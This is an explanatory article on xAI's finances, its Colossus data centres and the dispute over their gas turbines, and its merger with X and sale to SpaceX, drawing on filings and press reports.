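# xAI's corporate growth under Elon Musk: funding, Colossus and the X merger

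## The company and the money it raised

xAI, whose official name since October 2026 is SpaceX Super Intelligence, is an American artificial intelligence company. It makes Grok, a family of large language models that answer questions, write text and computer code, and generate images and video. Elon Musk founded it in March 2023 with eleven researchers, most of them from Google, Google's DeepMind laboratory, OpenAI and Microsoft, and the first Grok came out that November. The company has since changed its name and owner several times:

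- March 2023: Musk incorporates X.AI Corp.
- 28 March 2025: xAI takes over X, the social network formerly called Twitter. A new parent, X.AI Holdings Corp., owns both.
- 2 February 2026: SpaceX, Musk's rocket and satellite company, buys xAI. The business later goes by the name SpaceXAI.
- June 2026: SpaceX sells shares to the public for the first time.
- October 2026: SpaceX renames the business SpaceX Super Intelligence.

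A company like xAI needs money long before it has much to sell. Training a large model means repeatedly adjusting billions or trillions of internal numbers against enormous quantities of text, which takes tens of thousands of specialised chips (GPUs) working together for weeks or months. Somebody has to buy the chips, house them and find the electricity before training can start. Capital expenditure, or spending on lasting assets such as chips and buildings, rose at xAI and X combined from $463 million in 2023 to $5.6 billion in 2024 and $12.7 billion in 2025.

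Sales came nowhere near covering the cost of Grok, so the money had to come from investors and lenders. Nearly all the revenue of xAI and X in 2023 and 2024 came from X's advertising, subscriptions and data licences, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the preliminary prospectus for the June share sale.

### Selling shares

xAI sold preferred shares, whose holders get their money back ahead of ordinary shareholders if the company is wound up, in five series. At the time the public had little to go on beyond the announced totals and three valuations, one from Musk (Series B) and two from unnamed sources (Series C and E). (A valuation is the price of the whole company implied by what investors pay for a part.) The share counts and prices below come from the prospectus, which makes it possible to check the older figures.

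| Series | Announced | Price per share | Shares | Money raised | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | $1.00 | 1,000 million | $1.0 billion | – |
| B | May 2024 | $11.97 | 585 million | $7.0 billion | $24 billion (Musk) |
| C | December 2024 | $21.65 | 277 million | $6.0 billion | about $50 billion (unnamed sources) |
| D | July 2025 | $36.56 | 175 million | $6.4 billion | a little over $100 billion (estimate) |
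| E | January 2026 | $75.46 | 265 million | $20.0 billion | about $230 billion (unnamed sources) |

In May 2024 xAI announced that it had raised $6 billion to bring its first products to market, build computing infrastructure and speed up research. The investors included the investment firms Valor Equity Partners, Vy Capital, Andreessen Horowitz and Sequoia Capital, the fund manager Fidelity, and Prince Alwaleed bin Talal of Saudi Arabia with his Kingdom Holding. Musk said the company was valued at $18 billion before the new money, which made it $24 billion afterwards. The prospectus lists $7.0 billion for this series, $1 billion more than the announcement, presumably because xAI kept selling shares at the same price afterwards.

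xAI raised the second $6 billion in December 2024, for much the same purposes. Most of the earlier investors took part again, along with BlackRock, Morgan Stanley, state-backed funds from Qatar, Oman and Abu Dhabi, and the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD. The valuation of about $50 billion comes only from press reports, but the share prices support it. A company worth $24 billion at $11.97 a share has about 2.0 billion shares. At $21.65 each, those shares are worth $43 billion, and the new $6 billion brings the total to $49 billion.

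Morgan Stanley arranged the next raise and announced it at the start of July 2025. It consisted of $5 billion of shares and $5 billion of debt, for data centres and the development of Grok. The prospectus also gives a higher figure for these shares, $6.4 billion, of which SpaceX bought $2.0 billion. The raise had no official valuation. The estimate in the table multiplies the Series D price by the number of shares implied by the press valuation of $230 billion for January 2026, so it is only as reliable as that valuation.

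In January 2026 xAI said it had raised $20 billion for more computing capacity, new products and research, exceeding its $15 billion target. It named Valor, StepStone, Fidelity, the Qatar Investment Authority, Abu Dhabi's MGX and Baron Capital as investors, with Nvidia and the network-equipment maker Cisco as strategic partners. Tesla also invested. xAI had already raised $13.5 billion of the total by 31 December 2025, by selling 179 million of the 265 million Series E shares it had authorised.

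The five series raised a total of about $40 billion in under three years, a small part of it from Musk's other companies. For comparison, SpaceX says it has raised just over $9 billion in equity for its entire rocket and satellite business since 2002.

### Chips on lease

Even that did not buy enough chips, so xAI began renting them through Valor, whose founder sits on SpaceX's board. An investment vehicle run by Valor raises its own money, buys the computing equipment and leases it to an xAI subsidiary for a fixed term. A parent company guarantees the rent, so the vehicle can collect from the parent if the subsidiary fails to pay. Since the takeover, the guarantor has been SpaceX or one of its subsidiaries.

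SpaceX lists three of these leases, with total payments of $6,986 million, $6,633 million and $6,587 million, or about $20.2 billion together. The subsidiaries paid $885 million in 2025 and $1,917 million in the first four months of 2026, or roughly $480 million a month.

The leases are in substance borrowing. If xAI had bought the same chips with a bank loan and pledged them as security, it would have had the chips at once and owed fixed instalments for years, and the lender could have seized the equipment and pursued the parent for the rest of the debt. The leases put xAI in nearly the same position. The rent has to cover what the vehicle paid for the chips plus a return, which functions as interest, and xAI owes the rent whether or not the chips earn anything. Under a plain lease, however, the vehicle still owns the equipment at the end, so it bears the risk that three- or four-year-old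 chips are worth very little.

Leases can also be easy to overlook. SpaceX's minimum lease payments totaled $5.8 billion at the end of March 2026, but more than $17 billion of Valor rent was still due after April, so most of that rent must fall outside the total. Some of it may be in the $29.1 billion of debt that SpaceX reported for the same date. Leasing can also be expensive. The group has some older leases, dating from 2024, of the type that accountants already treat as debt, with an average built-in interest rate of 22.6%.

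### Loans, bonds and the stock market

xAI had ordinary debt as well: a fixed-rate loan, a floating-rate loan, and notes that paid 12.5% a year and gave their holders a claim on the company's assets. That is what lenders charge a borrower they consider risky. X had brought loans of its own into the group.

In March 2026, a month after buying xAI, SpaceX took out a $20 billion bridge loan, a short-term loan meant to be replaced by more permanent financing. It used the money to pay off all three xAI debts and two of X's loans. The new loan needed no collateral and charged interest at 0.75 to 1.75 percentage points above SOFR, a benchmark rate for overnight lending. xAI's prospects had hardly changed in a month, but lenders could now rely on SpaceX's Connectivity business for repayment. That business, mainly the Starlink satellite internet service, made an operating profit of $4.4 billion in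 2025. Paying off the old debts early was one of the two main causes of a $1.9 billion charge in SpaceX's first-quarter accounts, along with a fall in the value of its digital assets.

In June, SpaceX sought up to $25 billion from the bond market to refinance the bridge loan and drew $89 billion in orders, as reported by Stanciuc (2026) in *SpaceX draws $89 billion in demand for its debut bond sale*. It issued the full $25 billion, according to the broker XTB. Within about four months, debt that had carried 12.5% interest had become the debt of a company with an investment-grade credit rating.

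The same month, SpaceX offered 555,555,555 shares at an expected price of $135 each, to raise $75 billion, or about $74.4 billion after fees. The final price was $135, according to Axios' *SpaceX tops revenue expectations in first earnings report after IPO* (2026). SpaceX listed AI computing infrastructure first among its uses for the money, ahead of rockets and satellites.

Since the takeover, SpaceX has raised money for the whole group, so outsiders can't tell exactly which money funds Grok. The group's spending gives a fair idea, though. Its capital expenditure was $18.4 billion in the second quarter of 2026, and ICT Business puts the AI share at $15.8 billion.

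### From buying computers to renting them out

SpaceX reports xAI and X together as its AI segment, and it has restated earlier years as if it had always owned both. The last column of the table shows capital expenditure divided by revenue.

| Period | Revenue | Operating result | Capital expenditure | Capital expenditure per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $2,620 million | –$1,561 million | $5,633 million | $2.15 |
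| 2025 | $3,201 million | –$6,355 million | $12,727 million | $3.98 |
| First quarter 2026 | $818 million | –$2,469 million | $7,723 million | $9.44 |
| Second quarter 2026 | $2.56 billion | –$1.26 billion | $15.8 billion | $6.17 |
| Third quarter 2026 | $7.56 billion | +$431 million | $16.44 billion | $2.17 |

The ratio of capital expenditure to revenue more than doubled between 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, then fell by about 75%. Capital expenditure doubled between the first and third quarters, but revenue grew ninefold over the same six months. SpaceX had started to rent its computers to other AI companies, and Grok subscriptions cannot account for most of the revenue growth.

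The first large tenant was Anthropic, whose Claude models compete directly with Grok. Agreements from May 2026 give it the use of about 325,000 Nvidia chips in Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, xAI's data centres in Memphis, Tennessee. SpaceX says the fee is $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a reduced rate in May and June 2026 while the capacity came into service. The total over the full term is roughly $45 billion. But after the first three months either side may end the agreements on 90 days' notice, so at any time SpaceX can count on about three months of fees, or $3.75 billion.

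Google has agreed to rent about 110,000 chips at $920 million a month, from October 2026 to June 2029. ICT Business also names Reflection AI, an American start-up that develops its own models, as a customer. SpaceX reported $14.1 billion of contracted sales from all the cloud agreements it signed in the second quarter, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). That is less than a third of what Anthropic alone would pay if it stayed for its full contract. The right to cancel probably explains the gap, since accountants count only what a customer has committed to pay.

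Three months of Anthropic's full fee come to $3.75 billion, half of the segment's third-quarter revenue. Google's term began after the quarter ended, so its contract can have added little, although *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) includes Google among the segment's sources of revenue.

The rise from the second quarter is harder to explain. One buyer, listed as "Customer B" in SpaceX's filing, accounted for 19.5% of SpaceX's revenue in that quarter, and The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030* says it was probably Anthropic. That share is about $1.5 billion, nearly all of the $1.6 billion from the cloud contracts. If Customer B is Anthropic, its payments rose by about $2.2 billion the next quarter while the segment's revenue rose by $5.0 billion, so the other $2.8 billion of the increase came from elsewhere.

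In April 2026 SpaceX secured an option to buy Anysphere, a San Francisco company, for $60 billion in SpaceX shares. Anysphere makes Cursor, a tool that helps programmers write code with AI. Ending the agreement would have cost SpaceX $10 billion in fees. SpaceX decided during the second quarter to buy the company, and Cursor joined its AI segment in August. SpaceX wanted Cursor's record of how programmers work to train Grok, and a steady customer for its computers. The purchase took no cash, but at $135 a share it would require about 444 million new shares, four fifths as many as SpaceX had just sold to the public.

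Cursor's sales are unlikely to explain the whole gap. Cursor was in the accounts for two months at most, so it would have needed sales of $1.4 billion a month, or $17 billion a year, to do so. A fast-growing company of that size would probably have sold for more than $60 billion. Other rental contracts probably account for some of the difference.

On a favourable reading, xAI has found a business that covers its costs. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX's IPO filing* gives the most optimistic version, in which a data centre earns back its cost in 2.2 months even if that cost was double what SpaceX had disclosed. This calculation can only cover a small part of the investment, presumably the buildings without the chips. Anthropic pays $2.75 billion in 2.2 months, whereas the AI segment's capital expenditure from the start of 2024 to March 2026 was $26.1 billion. Anthropic's fee would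 take about 21 months to cover that full amount, before electricity, staff and the rent on the Valor chips. That would still be quick, provided that Anthropic remains a customer.

The less favourable reading is that xAI has become a company that rents computers to a handful of its rivals. Its own obligations run for years, and its rent to Valor is fixed and guaranteed, but its largest customer can leave on three months' notice. Either side can give that notice, and SpaceX presents this as an advantage because it could take the machines back for Grok. But Morningstar concludes that Grok can hardly be what protects the business if its owner lets a direct competitor use the computers that train it.

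The accounts support the favourable reading only in a narrow sense. In the third quarter, sales covered running costs, including depreciation of the chips, and left a profit before interest of 6% of revenue. Capital expenditure was 38 times that profit, and the segment still depends on outside money and the rest of SpaceX for its growth.

Within days of those results, in late October, Musk wrote on X that SpaceX had closed a $40 billion debt deal to buy chips, according to MarketWatch's *Musk says SpaceX landed a $40 billion debt deal* (2026). The amount is based on his statement. SpaceX can repay most of the debt early, and the chips will arrive in 2027, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Elon Musk says SpaceX has raised $40bn in debt*. A few days before Musk's post, DiMauro and Hoffman (2026) reported in *SpaceX $40 billion debt deal gets pricey as AI fears spread* that the terms were getting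 worse for SpaceX. Musk expects many of the firms that rent out AI chips to fail or merge, but SpaceX's spending suggests he does not expect it to be one of them. Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX closes $40 billion debt financing for GPUs* puts additional capital spending in the fourth quarter at up to $40 billion, as much as the AI segment spent in the first nine months of the year.

Analysts expect the borrowing to continue. Gerut cites a forecast that SpaceX's debt will rise from $50.7 billion in 2025 to $350 billion in 2029. The starting figure is almost exactly SpaceX's total liabilities at the end of 2025, which include unpaid bills and customers' advance payments, so the forecast may cover more than loans and bonds. In August, SpaceX's finance chief said the cloud contracts and Cursor put annualised revenue of $100 billion by December within reach, according to Fortune (2026). Revenue for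 the whole group was $14.6 billion in the third quarter, or $58 billion a year, and Google's fee adds another $11 billion.

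## The Colossus data centres and the dispute over their gas turbines

xAI spent much of this money in Memphis, where it wanted a data centre quickly. Musk has said a new building could have taken up to two years, so the company looked for an empty factory. It found a former Electrolux plant in an industrial park in South Memphis, according to Scientific American's *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus*, and a subsidiary began leasing it in March 2024.

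Energy Central's *Massive xAI Colossus supercomputer is now connected to new substation in Tennessee!* gives the claimed construction time for Colossus 1 as 122 days, plus another 92 to double it from 100,000 Nvidia chips to 200,000. Sources give different opening dates because they count different events as the opening. Musk first switched the machines on in July 2024. *Largest AI Data Center* (Cottier, 2026) puts the launch in August, and Neowin's *These are the biggest AI data centers owned by Big Tech* puts it in September, probably because the first 100,000 chips took weeks to bring into use. Tom's Hardware's *Musk’s Colossus is fully operational with 200,000 GPUs backed by Tesla batteries* dates "full operational capacity" to 2025, when a new substation connected the site to the main grid.

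xAI acquired the site of Colossus 2, in the Whitehaven district of Memphis, in March 2025. The first 110,000 chips were running by October, another 110,000 by April 2026 and at least 220,000 more by mid-June, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*. Epoch AI is a research group that estimates the size of data centres from satellite images, cooling equipment and company filings. It puts the computers there at 946 megawatts. Adding the 340 megawatts in Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* gives 1.29 gigawatts for the two sites, with roughly 660,000 chips.

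These figures exclude cooling. For a site of this kind, Epoch AI usually adds about 40% to estimate the whole facility's peak demand (*Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, 2026). On that basis, Colossus 2 would need about 1.3 gigawatts, as much as a large power station produces. xAI has also bought a warehouse in Southaven for a third data centre, Macrohardrr, and in July 2026 Musk announced a fourth, Minihard, in Memphis.

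### Why xAI brought its own power

The Electrolux factory had a grid connection of about 8 megawatts, but the first phase of Colossus needed at least 150. Memphis Light, Gas and Water, the city's utility, had to arrange a new substation at xAI's expense. The substation was not ready in January 2025, when Fortune (2025) reported that xAI was running temporary generators.

Waiting for power would have been expensive. The energy-data firm Cleanview estimates that AI data centres can bring in $10 million to $12 million a year per megawatt, so 150 idle megawatts would cost their owner at least $1.5 billion a year in sales. Gas turbines on trailers avoid the wait because they arrive by road and generate electricity from natural gas without a new power station or transmission line.

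The turbines also emit nitrogen oxides, which form when heat inside the turbine makes nitrogen and oxygen from the air combine. These gases irritate the lungs and help form ozone, the main ingredient of smog. The exhaust also contains fine particles, which can harm the heart and lungs, and formaldehyde, which causes cancer. Injecting water into the turbine reduces nitrogen oxides by cooling the flame. Selective catalytic reduction, which treats the exhaust with a catalyst, can remove far more, but it takes time to install.

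Under the Clean Air Act, the main US law on air pollution, a company needs an air permit before it builds a major stationary source. For a plant like this one, "major" means it could emit 250 tons or more of a regulated pollutant a year. The applicant must model the effect on local air, show that the plant will not cause or contribute to pollution above federal limits, and install the best available pollution controls. The public can comment. Smaller stationary sources generally need a state permit too.

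xAI's argument for doing without one was that its turbines were mobile and temporary. The Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality (MDEQ) accepted this in a letter of July 2025, on the condition that each turbine stayed on its trailer and left within 12 months. Mississippi's rules do exempt "mobile sources". But opponents say the term covers cars, trains and construction equipment, which pollute as they move. A federal standard for turbines counts them as stationary unless they move while working, even if they sit on a vehicle. The state's list of exemptions has no entry for short stays either, according to the NAACP's *Complaint* (2026). The machines in question weigh 200,000 pounds and are over 100 feet long, as the plaintiffs describe them in Bloomberg Government's *NAACP Asks Judge to Order Elon Musk’s xAI to Shut Down* (2026).

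### Memphis, 2024 to 2025

By August 2024 xAI had 16 turbines at Colossus 1, with a combined capacity of about 105 megawatts, but no air permit for them. Early in 2025 it applied for a permit for 15 permanent turbines while continuing to add temporary ones. The Southern Environmental Law Center, a non-profit, had the site photographed from the air and counted 35 turbines. The NAACP put their combined capacity at 421 megawatts, about four times that of the previous summer.

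The centre threatened to sue, and in July 2025 the Shelby County Health Department approved the 15 permanent turbines, with a limit of 87 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. Opponents appealed, but the appeal was dismissed in December 2025 as moot, with no live dispute left to settle. The dismissal left open whether xAI had needed permits for the earlier turbines, most of which had gone by then. One of the centre's lawyers told Scientific American that they disappeared around the time similar ones began appearing in Mississippi.

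### Southaven, from August 2025

xAI executive Brent Mayo had told a public meeting that the company would be "copying and pasting" what it did at Colossus 1. In July 2025, xAI's subsidiary MZX Tech bought a site in Southaven, across the state line and about a mile from Colossus 2. The first three turbines were on the site on 1 August, three days after MDEQ's letter.

| Date | Temporary turbines on site | Who counted |
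|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 3 | xAI's consultants |
| October 2025 | 18 | NAACP, from aerial photographs |
| January 2026 | 27 | NAACP, from aerial photographs |
| May 2026 | 46 | MDEQ |
| June 2026 | 60 | MDEQ |
| July 2026 | 69 | MDEQ |

Other published totals fit this series. *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (Route Fifty, 2026) reports 57 turbines, based on court filings in June, and *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports 59, based on regulators' emails. Both counts were probably taken while the fleet was still growing. Its capacity rose from 495 megawatts with 27 turbines to about 1,775 megawatts in July, comparable to that of the largest power plants in Mississippi.

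In January 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) revised its rules for gas turbines and said that temporary ones may still need permits if they exceed federal emissions thresholds. Putting turbines on trailers or using them only briefly therefore does not automatically exempt them. Whether they exceed a threshold can depend on whether regulators count them individually or together. The NAACP estimates that the first 27 could emit 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. That averages 63 tons each, well under the 250-ton threshold, but the total is almost seven times the threshold.

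MDEQ still described the machines as "temporary-mobile" when its permit board met in March, the Mississippi Free Press reported. Nearly two weeks after the EPA's decision, the news organisation Floodlight had flown a thermal camera over the site and found unpermitted turbines running. *Drone Footage Shows Musk's AI Power Plant Flouting Clean Air Regulations* (Simon, 2026) presented this as defiance of the EPA. The heat in the images is good evidence that the turbines were on, but it can't show how much they emitted.

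### The NAACP's lawsuit

The NAACP, a US civil rights organisation, sued xAI and MZX Tech on 14 April 2026. It has members near the plant and argues that the pollution affects an area where a much larger share of residents are Black than in the country as a whole. The Clean Air Act lets private groups bring such citizen suits when regulators do not sue.

The complaint makes three claims:

- xAI built and ran a stationary source without the state permits it needed.
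- The plant is a major source of nitrogen oxides and carbon monoxide, so it also needed a federal-standard permit and the best available controls.
- It could emit about 19 tons of formaldehyde a year, and the threshold for a major source of a hazardous pollutant is 10 tons.

The other estimates are 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides, 580 tons of carbon monoxide and 180 tons of fine particles a year. These are potential emissions, the amounts the turbines could release if they all ran at full capacity all year. Actual emissions will be lower if some turbines stand idle. In October, the plaintiffs' lawyers estimated in Earthjustice's *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026) that the enlarged fleet's potential emissions of nitrogen oxides were more than 5,000 tons.

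The limits in xAI's later permit for 41 permanent turbines on the same site show roughly how much the controls reduce emissions. The permit allows 423 tons of nitrogen oxides a year from 1,200 megawatts. The 27 temporary turbines could emit four times as much from less than half the capacity, or about ten times as much per megawatt. Only 14 of them had catalytic reduction, and the larger ones relied on water injection.

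The NAACP wants the court to declare that xAI broke the law, stop the turbines until they have permits, and order pollution controls and other measures to offset the harm. It also seeks penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. For one continuous violation from August 2025 to the start of December 2026, the maximum is about $61 million, which Anthropic pays for its share of Colossus every day and a half. A court could count several violations, but an order to switch off the turbines would still threaten xAI much more than the fines. In May the NAACP asked for a preliminary injunction to stop the turbines while the case continued. Earthjustice's *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities* lists the main rulings up to the end of October, and none of them decides that request.

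xAI replied that it had relied on MDEQ's letter. It also argued that the NAACP cannot sue on behalf of its members, that states have "primary responsibility" for air quality, and that citizen suits are unconstitutional because only the executive branch can enforce federal law, according to Our Tupelo. Mississippi's governor, Tate Reeves, wrote that an injunction could disrupt the state's economy.

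In June the US Justice Department moved to join the case and have it dismissed. The Washington Times (2026) reported that its grounds included national security and federal control over enforcement. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in a sworn declaration that Grok was one of only four proprietary frontier models able to support national security work. The Pentagon had awarded xAI a contract worth up to $200 million in the summer of 2025.

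The security argument has some force, because xAI trains Grok at Colossus 2 and the turbines are the site's main source of power. But by June SpaceX had agreed to rent roughly half the chips at the two sites to Anthropic, a competitor. This suggests that it could probably keep serving a military customer on less electricity, although moving the work would take time.

Judge Debra M. Brown ruled on 19 October that the Justice Department could join the case but could not end it on its own authority. She found "no 'fairly possible' interpretation" of the Clean Air Act that would give the government that power. Shortly before her ruling, a federal appeals court had refused to pause the case. The department still maintains that it can end the suit, and in October it filed a claim against the NAACP seeking a declaration to that effect, according to *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution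 case against xAI* (Moltzen, 2026).

On 30 October the same judge denied xAI's own request to dismiss the case. She held that the turbines are not mobile sources under Mississippi's rules and that citizen suits are constitutional. She accepted that MDEQ had told xAI it needed no permit, but said the agency's view did not bind the court (Stan 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*). The ruling removes xAI's main defence without deciding whether the company violated the Act, and MDEQ's letter may now matter mostly as a reason for a lower penalty.

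### What people have measured in the air

Measurements of the air near the plant are much scarcer than estimates of what the turbines could emit. Taylor Logsdon, who lives in the Colonial Hills neighbourhood beside the Southaven plant, put up three air monitors at her home. A preliminary analysis of four months of readings found fine particles above the EPA's daily standard about a third of the time. The monitors can't distinguish turbine exhaust from pollution from traffic or other industry, and readings from one address are weak evidence about the rest of the town.

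Engadget's *SpaceXAI says it will take a year to fully remove unpermitted gas* quotes the company as saying in the summer that its data "shows that local air quality continues to meet or exceed EPA standards". That is hard to reconcile with official monitoring data, cited by the NAACP, showing ozone above the federal standard for several years in both Memphis and DeSoto County, where Southaven lies. But high-ozone days in DeSoto County have been increasing since 2019, before the turbines were installed, so these readings can't show how much xAI has added.

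According to Parameter, researchers at the University of Tennessee linked xAI's early turbines to worse air quality across Greater Memphis, but this second-hand report does not settle the matter. Isolating the plant's contribution would require air readings upwind and downwind of it and records of when each turbine ran.

### Noise, water, taxes and jobs

An acoustics firm reported in March 2026 that low-frequency noise from xAI's plant could be four to 16 times as loud as the background in a quiet suburb, depending on distance. xAI built a $7 million sound wall, but Scientific American found that it did little to muffle the drone. Residents have filed a proposed class action over lost sleep and falling house prices. William Jerome, a Southaven alderman, defends the company's conduct as "unpermitted" but "not illegal", yet he advises other towns to keep data centres far from homes.

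The main complaint about water in Memphis is that xAI promised to build a plant to supply recycled water, then paused construction with the work partly finished. The local group Protect Our Aquifer says finishing it would cost another $100 million. The city had no binding agreement, and its attorney acknowledged that the city was relying on "goodwill and corporate partnership". xAI's president has told the mayor that work could restart in early 2027. Colossus 2 relies on air-cooled equipment, which should need less water than evaporative cooling.

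Supporters in Memphis point to xAI's taxes. Companies there often negotiate property tax cuts of up to 75%, but Mayor Paul Young says xAI asked for none. A city ordinance reserves a quarter of the property tax from xAI's facilities, up to $100 million, for projects within five miles of two of the company's sites. Some council members are not satisfied, and in August the council gave initial approval to a temporary pause on new data centres.

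Southaven's mayor expects about $60 million in extra revenue for the city, the county and the schools, and more than 100 jobs. Governor Reeves calls the expansion, at more than $20 billion, the largest private investment in the state's history. If the final number of jobs is close to the mayor's figure, the investment works out to around $200 million per job, so the benefit to residents depends almost entirely on how the authorities spend the tax money.

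There is also a national argument for the turbines. In March 2026 xAI signed a voluntary White House pledge that AI companies will "build, bring, or buy" their own electricity, so that households do not pay for it through higher bills. In Southaven that approach protects electricity customers across the region but puts a power station beside people's homes.

### Where the turbines stand in December 2026

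MDEQ had said it would consider enforcement if any turbine stayed longer than 12 months. On 30 July 2026, two days before the first turbines reached that limit, a state commission acting through MDEQ signed an agreement allowing 13 of them to run until the end of the year because the permanent plant was late. The rest leave on a rolling timetable. The 42 turbines added in 2026 can remain into 2027, and the company says all 69 will be gone by July 2027, according to the Memphis Flyer. Environmental groups object that the agreement permits another year of illegal pollution. The agreement also weakens the state's original reasoning, since the exemption depended on every turbine leaving within a year.

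Mississippi's permit board unanimously approved an air permit for the permanent plant's 41 turbines in March 2026, after a February public hearing that drew more than 300 people, none of them supporters. Emails quoted by the NAACP show EPA and MDEQ staff discussing the "rush to get this permit finalized". Opponents challenged the decision, but the board upheld it after a two-day hearing in November, as Ireland (2026) reported in *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven*. At least 27 of the turbines were under construction in July. The plant will be much cleaner per megawatt than the temporary fleet, but it is meant to run continuously. It could emit over 6 million tons of greenhouse gases a year, according to xAI figures reported in Floodlight's *Mississippi regulators greenlight xAI’s Southaven power plant despite strong public opposition*.

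xAI has a separate permit problem on the ground. MDEQ inspectors found in July that MZX Tech had started building on about 30 acres in Southaven without the permits that protect streams from construction run-off. The maximum penalty is $25,000 a day, and SpaceX has told investors that the total could reach $6.1 million, according to Daily Press' *SpaceXAI started Southaven data center construction without water permits, Mississippi alleges* (2026). The company says it is cooperating and expects to settle.

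Even with every permit, the permanent plant looks too small. It will supply 1.2 gigawatts, slightly less than Colossus 2 probably already needs at its peak. Epoch AI expects the computers there to reach 1.5 gigawatts by early 2027, or about 2.1 gigawatts with cooling. In August 2026 SpaceX asked the Tennessee Valley Authority, the federal utility that supplies Memphis, to deliver more electricity directly to the site (Hardiman, *SpaceXAI asks for more power*). Without that supply or another new source, xAI would have to shut down its last temporary turbines just as Colossus 2 needs more power than the permanent ones can generate.

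## The merger with X and the sale to SpaceX

Musk controlled both buyer and seller when xAI acquired X, and again when SpaceX acquired xAI ten months later. In both deals the buyer paid entirely in its own shares, so the outcome for each group of owners depended on how many shares it received.

### X before the merger

Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 for $44 billion, including $13 billion borrowed from seven banks. Many advertisers then left. Twitter's revenue was $5.1 billion in 2021, but X and xAI together took in $2.6 billion in 2024, nearly all of it from X. When Musk dropped the Twitter name in 2023, the company wrote down the value of its brand by $3.8 billion. By late 2024 Fidelity, one of X's investors, had cut its valuation of X to about $12 billion, according to TechSpot.

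X's debt was large relative to its earnings. X, xAI and SpaceX together had $1.58 billion of interest costs in 2024, and X owed almost all of the debt. *All in the Family* (Davis, 2025), an analysis of the merger for the valuation firm Mercer Capital, puts X's own earnings that year before interest, taxes and depreciation at about $1.2 billion on a generous measure.

X and xAI already worked closely together. X built Grok into its app in 2023. It also gave xAI access to its data in return for 250 million xAI shares. Davis estimates that this stake was 25% of xAI at first and about 12% by the time of the merger.

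X's position improved in early 2025 as some advertisers returned. In February it raised $1 billion at a valuation of $33 billion, and Musk was reportedly among the buyers. The banks also found investors for the loans, which they had been unable to sell for two years.

### How the share exchange worked

On 28 March 2025 Musk announced that xAI had acquired X. He valued xAI at $80 billion and X at $33 billion, which was $45 billion less $12 billion of debt. Shareholders received 2.776 shares in a new parent company for each X share and one for each xAI share.

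On Musk's figures the combined company was worth $113 billion, and X's owners were due 33/113 of it, or 29%. Other valuations would have given these results:

| X | xAI | Share for X's owners |
|---|---|---|
| $33 billion | $80 billion | 29% |
| $20 billion | $80 billion | 20% |
| $66 billion | $160 billion | 29% |

The ratio between the two valuations determined how the merged company was divided between X's owners and xAI's, so doubling both valuations would not have changed either group's share. If X was really worth $20 billion and xAI $80 billion, X's owners received 29% of a $100 billion company, or $9 billion more than X was worth, at the expense of xAI's owners. An investor who owned 1% of each company would own 1% of the merged company at any ratio.

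X owned a stake in xAI worth about $9.6 billion at Musk's price, and the valuations of both companies include it. Counting the stake only once lowers the combined company's value to $103.4 billion and raises the share of X's owners to about 32%. The social network itself accounted for $23.4 billion of X's $33 billion valuation.

### Who set the valuations

An xAI investor told Bensinger that Musk did not ask investors to approve the merger (*Musk's social media firm X bought by his AI company*). Morgan Stanley, which had been the lead lender for the Twitter purchase, advised both xAI and X. Sullivan & Cromwell's *xAI and X Merge in a $113 Billion Transaction* (2025) lists Musk, xAI and X as the law firm's clients in the deal.

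When one person controls both sides of a deal, companies usually protect other shareholders by forming a special committee of directors with no personal interest in it, then holding a vote of the outside owners. Davis did not know whether either board had formed such a committee. He thought Morgan Stanley had probably not given a fairness opinion, a bank's formal statement that a price is financially fair. "Morgan Stanley did not negotiate with itself," he wrote. It is therefore most likely that nobody independent of Musk bargained over the ratio.

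The valuations had some basis in earlier share sales. X's $33 billion valuation matched the one from its February fundraising, and xAI had reportedly just raised money at $75 billion. But Musk reportedly took part in X's fundraising, which makes it weaker evidence of the company's value. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, told Bensinger it was no coincidence that X's $45 billion price, including debt, was $1 billion more than Musk had paid for Twitter.

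At Fidelity's $12 billion valuation, X's owners would have received only 13% of the combined company. The rising value of X's xAI shares explains a few billion dollars of the gap between that and $33 billion, and the rest required a strong recovery at X. X's advertising revenue rose 7% in 2025 but was still a fifth below its 2023 level, so $33 billion looks like a generous valuation.

### What the merger changed

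Musk said the merger would "combine the data, models, compute, distribution and talent" of the two companies. xAI already had X's data and a place in its app, so the merger mainly made that access permanent. It may also have made it easier for the companies to work more closely together. In April 2026, X began introducing a rebuilt advertising system that uses AI to choose and place adverts. The evidence on talent is less encouraging, as severance and related costs from job cuts that X had begun in 2022 rose from $147 million in 2024 to $487 million in 2025.

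Executives also thought a combined company could raise money more easily, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Maginative's *Musk Combines xAI and X in Mega Merger Valued Over $110 Billion*. This reason fits later events best, since xAI borrowed $5 billion within three months of the merger and sold more than $26 billion of shares within ten, although investors were eager to fund AI companies in general.

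### Did xAI rescue X's investors and lenders?

X's shareholders did well from the merger. They had invested roughly $31 billion in 2022, the purchase price minus the bank loans, and the merger valued their shares at slightly more than that. They also exchanged their stake in a struggling social network for a stake in a fast-growing AI company.

The original banks gained less from the merger than the investors who bought their loans, because the banks had sold most of the loans beforehand. Davis says they accepted modest discounts. The investors benefited because a larger company now backed X. SpaceX repaid them early, in March 2026, and the contract for one $6 billion loan required a premium of about 7%, or $425 million.

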